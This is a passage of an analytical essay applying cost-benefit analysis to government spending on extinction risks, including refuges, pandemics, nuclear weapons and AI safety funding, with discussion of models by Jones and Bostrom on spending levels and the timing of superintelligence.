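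These results show that many people's views on extinction change once they think about the future, but not that anyone would pay to prevent it. A person can sincerely judge extinction to be uniquely bad and still prefer to spend the $5 on something else, and people often name larger sums in surveys than they actually pay. The 77% figure also depends on an optimistic assumption that respondents may not share. If only the 23% who held this view without prompting were willing to pay, each would have to contribute about $22 a year to bring the national average to $5. That is not a large sum, but it is an extra tax for a benefit that almost none of them would live to see.

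Shulman and Thornley expect longtermists to raise altruistic willingness to pay (AWTP) by persuading people. They point out that environmentalism grew from a fringe movement into a major moral cause in about six decades. But environmentalists could also promise living people cleaner air and water, and advocates of refuges have less to offer them.

Support for refuges may not always be so hard to win. Boyd, a New Zealand researcher on catastrophic risk, responded to the paper by pointing out that preparing an island as a refuge also protects the people who already live there. New Zealand might be able to grow enough food for its people in a nuclear winter, but it imports all its refined fuel and would struggle to run its farm machinery if trade collapsed. He suggests preparing to make biofuel locally. A measure like this could pass an ordinary cost-benefit test in New Zealand and also improve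 humanity's chances of recovery.

### A promise to stop there

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should make a lasting commitment to the CBA-driven policy. They reject supporting it only as a tactic, whether by asking for more once governments have adopted it or by asking for more in private. They think longtermists have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences, and that a lasting commitment would also serve longtermists' own aims.

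Shulman and Thornley compare the situation to a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveller is stranded in the desert, and a passing driver will take him home only in return for a reward. The traveller has no money with him, so he can only promise to pay later. Once he is home, he will have no selfish reason to keep his word. The driver can see whether he means it, so the traveller is better off being the kind of person who will pay, because otherwise he will be left behind.

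Longtermists are in the traveller's position. They need public support to influence policy, and people may refuse it if they suspect longtermists will later use government to burden them for the sake of the far future. A credible promise to push only for policies justified by cost-benefit analysis and altruistic willingness to pay removes this fear. Living people then get protection that few others would have campaigned for, and future people get a lower risk of extinction. The two sides also avoid wasting money on lobbying against each other.

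The comparison is less exact on credibility. Parfit's driver can tell whether the traveller is sincere, but voters can't easily tell what a political movement would do with power, and no longtermist can make promises on behalf of the others. Shulman and Thornley suggest building a reputation for cooperation and writing the limit into executive orders and law. Executive orders offer only weak protection, as the quick reversal of the 2023 cost-benefit guidance showed.

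It is also unclear why longtermists should promise to stop exactly at this limit. Ord asked about a policy that costs $10 million and saves a tenth of a life in expectation. At $100 million per life, it fails any normal cost-benefit test, yet governments often adopt such safety rules and nobody calls them undemocratic. Thornley agreed, and said that a policy is democratically unacceptable only if its cost exceeds what citizens would pay by both a large factor and a large absolute amount.

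This was a sensible concession, but many policies fail a cost-benefit test and are still democratically acceptable. Spending a few billion dollars a year more on refuges than citizens would choose to pay is probably one of them. Voters would probably revolt against strong longtermism, but that is no reason to rule out this spending. The reason would have to be respect for citizens' preferences or the value of a clear promise, and a promise to stay within some modest budget might reassure people as well as a promise to stay within the cost-benefit limit.

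Another commenter disputed the claim that there are moral objections to "pursuing" democratically unacceptable policies. The commenter argued that most voters today would reject a ban on factory farming, but it would be absurd to say that vegans act wrongly by campaigning for one. Thornley replied that he had meant governments imposing such policies, and the revised chapter refers to "governments implementing" them. The commenter still wondered whether a representative government may sometimes overrule public opinion, for instance to protect the climate. Ord made the similar point that people admire leaders who saw what the public had not yet seen, as some did over slavery. He thought "democratically infeasible" would be a more accurate term.

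Ord also doubted that cost-benefit arguments would move politicians, since many people find them boring or even repellent. Thornley answered that the paper proposes a limit on what governments should fund, and doesn't require advocates to talk only about costs and benefits. They can invoke future generations in a speech, provided the policy they are asking for would pass a cost-benefit test. The two then agreed that their views were not far apart.

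The limit applies only to government policy. One commenter warned against confusing what governments should fund with what an altruist should work on. Even if preventing catastrophes is a bargain for the US government, someone who cares only about the present generation might do more good by giving to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. The paper's figures support this. Cutting the risk of an event that would kill 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation. At $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life, or $16,000 if the cut is 0.5 percentage points. GiveWell's top charities save a life for roughly $5,000. An altruist might still do better by lobbying for the package than by donating, since a successful campaign could move far more money than it cost.

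### Has the achievable policy been achieved?

The case for accepting the limit depends on governments adopting a policy driven by cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge some obstacles. People find it hard to imagine a global catastrophe, and although nearly everyone would benefit from a safer world, anyone who works to make it safer bears much of the burden and receives only a tiny share of the benefit. They hope that longtermists will take on this work for other people's sake.

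Boyd and his co-authors had reached a similar view while studying national risk assessments, in which governments rank threats to their countries. They argued that standard health economics already justifies action on extinction risks. They also argued that governments may neglect these risks because they don't know about them, see no way to reduce them or regard them as global problems. They proposed letting the public change the assumptions in these assessments and see how the results differ. Boyd also applied the democratic argument to inaction. He thinks a government's decision to knowingly neglect a risk is undemocratic too if it has no evidence that voters would approve.

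An early success was the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. It required a federal assessment of the risks, which the research organisation RAND published in 2024. But an assessment costs little. The commenter who had lobbied the British government said officials there were open to improving how they assess risks, but more reluctant to spend significant sums or to be held to account for spending too little.

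The US record on pandemics fits this description. According to Shulman and Thornley, the government spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, a tenth of the yearly cost of the biological measures in their package. Even after COVID-19, Congress did not provide the $88.2 billion the Biden administration requested. The PREVENT Pandemics Act contained only about $2 billion in new spending, and legislators dropped another $2.7 billion when they turned Biden's Build Back Better bill into the Inflation Reduction Act. In August 2025 the health department began cancelling mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

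Progress on nuclear weapons has been no better. Shulman and Thornley mention two recommendations that the Biden administration had followed. It extended New START, the treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, and in January 2022 it joined the other four recognised nuclear powers in declaring that a nuclear war must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. New START allowed only one extension, which ran out in February 2026. They also recommend bringing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty into force, but Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

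This weakens the argument that a CBA-driven policy would be easy to adopt because CBA is already standard practice. It doesn't suggest that voters would reject such a policy, and a strong longtermist one would surely have done worse. But US agencies have to weigh costs and benefits when they issue major regulations, while Congress doesn't have to when it sets a budget, and most of the package is new spending. The nuclear measures often also need the agreement of rival governments, which an American CBA can't secure.

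## What the method implies for AI taken alone

AI accounts for more than half of the risk in the calculation (1.05% a decade out of 1.85%) but only about 3% of the itemised cost. Shulman and Thornley don't work out whether the $10 billion for AI safety and governance would pay for itself, but their inputs are enough to calculate it.

On the cautious assumptions, cutting the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, so the $10 billion breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. On Ord's figures, about 680 of 65,000 worlds like ours would suffer an AI catastrophe this decade, and the spending would have to prevent one of those catastrophes to break even.

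The result holds under much lower forecasts. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe comes to about 0.28% a decade. Even if every such catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, the AI spending would break even by removing about 3% of the risk, far less than the 38% required of the whole package. This doesn't show that the research would work. A safety technique that looked reliable but wasn't could do harm by persuading companies to release dangerous systems sooner.

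### When the risk falls

Ord's 10% is the product of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that such AI, if it arrives, leads to an existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley spread this risk evenly over time. They acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away, which would make the risk this decade lower, though they expect people to be better prepared by then.

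The even spread could just as easily understate this decade's risk. Shulman and Thornley say their own expectations about timing are closer to those of machine learning researchers, who in a 2022 survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2059. Multiplying that 50% by Ord's 20% puts the whole 10% risk within 34 years, or about 3% a decade. The mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that Amodei thinks AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" could arrive as soon as late 2026, or perhaps a few years later. Ord told Wiblin (2026) that people consistently make big mistakes when they think about such dates.

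The next table shows how much the results depend on timing. The last column gives the value of removing one hundredth of the AI risk under the cautious assumptions, for comparison with the $10 billion cost.

| Forecast | AI risk this decade | Value of removing 1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's 10%, spread over a century | 1.05% | $68 billion |
| The same 10%, all by 2059 | 3% | $197 billion |
| The same 10%, all within 20 years | 5.1% | $331 billion |
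| The same 10%, all within ten years | 10% | $646 billion |
| Experts in 2026: 2% by 2050 | 0.8% | $54 billion |
| Metaculus in 2026: 5% by 2100 | 0.7% | $45 billion |
| Amodei: 25%, taken over 30 years | 9.1% | $590 billion |

The two lowest forecasts are not far below the risk in the paper, and the others are several times higher than it. But the table's figures are all for catastrophes that kill 5 billion people, and the experts' 2% may include much smaller disasters. If each killed only a tenth of humanity, the $54 billion would shrink to about $10 billion, which barely covers the cost.

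An early date also leaves less time for research to help, so the money might remove a smaller share of a larger risk. A later date gives research longer to mature, but discounting reduces the value of its benefits. If the benefit came after twenty years instead of ten, the $10 billion would have to cut the risk by 0.003 percentage points, which is twice as much as before but still very small.

### An economist's answer: a share of GDP

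Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, reaches a far larger figure, also without counting future generations. Jones, an economist at Stanford, cites Shulman and Thornley as having made the same basic point. In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The best share of income to spend on safety, *s*, satisfies this equation:

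s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01. He takes the risk to be 1% and values a life at $10 million, about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year. Multiplying these gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP on safety.

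He then builds a fuller model in which spending becomes less effective as it grows. In the baseline, he assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. He discounts the future at about 1% a year. The best policy in this model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

| Change from the baseline | Recommended share of GDP each year |
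|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as doubling the baseline population, with longer lives | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In 33%, the best amount was zero, because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. The high figures come mainly from the value placed on life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person. By comparison, Shulman and Thornley's $1 billion a year for AI is less than 0.004% of GDP.

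However, Jones's shares look too high even on his own inputs. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person about $134,000. In the model, this lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The model seems to include the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the lost consumption from only one. With the full cost included, the first dollar of safety spending in the baseline case buys about 40 cents of benefit. No spending would be worthwhile unless the risk were above about 2.4% or the money were more effective than Jones assumes.

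The same correction reduces the 1.8% from the simple equation to about 0.2% of GDP, or roughly $50 billion a year. That is still fifty times what Shulman and Thornley propose for AI. The two versions give such different answers because the simple equation implies that early spending achieves the most, while the fuller model makes the first billion dollars only slightly more effective than the trillions that follow. At the fuller model's rate, $10 billion would cut the risk by about 1 chance in 840,000, but Shulman and Thornley need a cut of 1 in 65,000. Their case for AI spending therefore depends on there being cheap, effective work that nobody has yet funded.

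### How much is already being spent?

Shulman and Thornley think such work exists because the world spends so little on it. They put spending on catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year, citing Ord's estimate of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. They also welcome $20 million in safety research grants from the US National Science Foundation. On these figures, their $1 billion a year would increase spending at least tenfold.

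Ord's estimate is out of date, though it remains in the 2025 revision. It predates the government institutes that test advanced AI, the first of which Britain set up in 2023. Any newer total would also depend on how much of the AI companies' own work is counted, since research that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product. In a forum post written with AI's help, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, Impatient_Longtermist (2025) claims that spending should be over 1,000 times higher. But the post's target of $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year comes from Jones's shares of GDP, so it has the same problem as those shares.

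If the true total is now several hundred million dollars, the cheapest opportunities may already have funding, and another billion would achieve less than it would have in 2020. But it could achieve much less and still pass a cost-benefit test, because the break-even point is so low.

### What delay would cost people now alive

Jones's spending model assumes that AI will be developed, and Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion covers only research and governance work. But they say that preventing an AI disaster probably requires companies to deploy advanced systems cautiously, leaving time for testing. If those systems would cure diseases and raise incomes, caution would delay those benefits, and no safety budget includes that loss.

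The paper's inputs imply that roughly 0.65% of Americans alive today will die each year of causes other than a global catastrophe. Suppose that advanced AI could prevent all these deaths, and that delaying it by a year let a year's worth of them happen. The delay would lead to as many American deaths as raising the risk of a global catastrophe by 1.2 percentage points. That is more than the entire AI risk for the decade if Ord's 10% is spread over a century. If the whole 10% falls within this decade, however, the delay would be worthwhile if it removed about an eighth of the risk.

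This is an extreme case because no technology would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, and most people who die in a given year are old and would lose fewer years than average. If the delay led to a tenth as many deaths, it would need to cut the risk by only about 0.12 percentage points.

Jones examined this trade-off earlier in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He supposed that AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carry a one-off risk of killing everyone, and asked how large a risk would be worth taking. The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value slowly, a risk of up to 35% is acceptable. On the more usual assumption that it loses value faster, the limit is 4.9%, and even infinite income would raise the limit only to about 7%.

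Longer lives make much more difference. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived to 200 on average instead of 100, the 4.9% would rise to 29%. This is because an extra decade of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra dollar does for someone already rich. Jones left out the option of waiting until safety research had reduced the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses and, after correcting a coding error in August 2025, found that pausing was best in some cases.

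### Bostrom's case for haste, and its critics

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped to found longtermism, has made the most detailed argument about delay from the standpoint of people now alive. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any risk of universal death below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

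Bostrom then allows for waiting while research makes AI safer. The best delay depends on the risk of launching today and on how fast that risk falls:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it to 18%. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, so it is worth waiting only a few months. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once developers have the actual system to study. His more detailed models therefore often favour developing the technology quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely.

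He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Computing power and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, making progress more sudden when it ended. A temporary pause might become a permanent ban. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

The 97% figure depends heavily on giving full weight to years of life many centuries away, which standard CBA doesn't do. If life after superintelligence is longer but no better, discounting those years at 3% a year in Bostrom's formula lowers the threshold to 44%, and using Shulman and Thornley's 7% rate lowers it to 26%. Both are still alarmingly high risks to accept.

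Häggström objects that Bostrom ignores what people want. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. The first objection is especially strong within CBA, which counts what people would pay, not the years they would gain. Bostrom accepts that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years, and some of his models allow for this aversion to risk. The best delays in those models are longer, but rarely by much.

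Commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also questioned the decision to count only people now alive. One objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he wasn't endorsing the exclusive focus on present people as the whole truth about ethics, and that governments come closer to it than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. But present people do care whether humanity survives, and an analysis that included their altruistic willingness to pay would justify less risk than Bostrom's. Jones makes a related point about his own model, which treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think extinction is worse.

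A government could accept the case for funding safety research without agreeing to slow AI down. Bostrom's models suggest that people who want AI soon should especially favor the research. In one version, with a 3% discount rate and some aversion to risk, launching today carries a 50% risk. If research reduces that risk by 10% a year, the best delay is 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is still about 21%. If research reduces it by 50% a year, the best delay is 3.6 years, and the risk at launch is about 4%.
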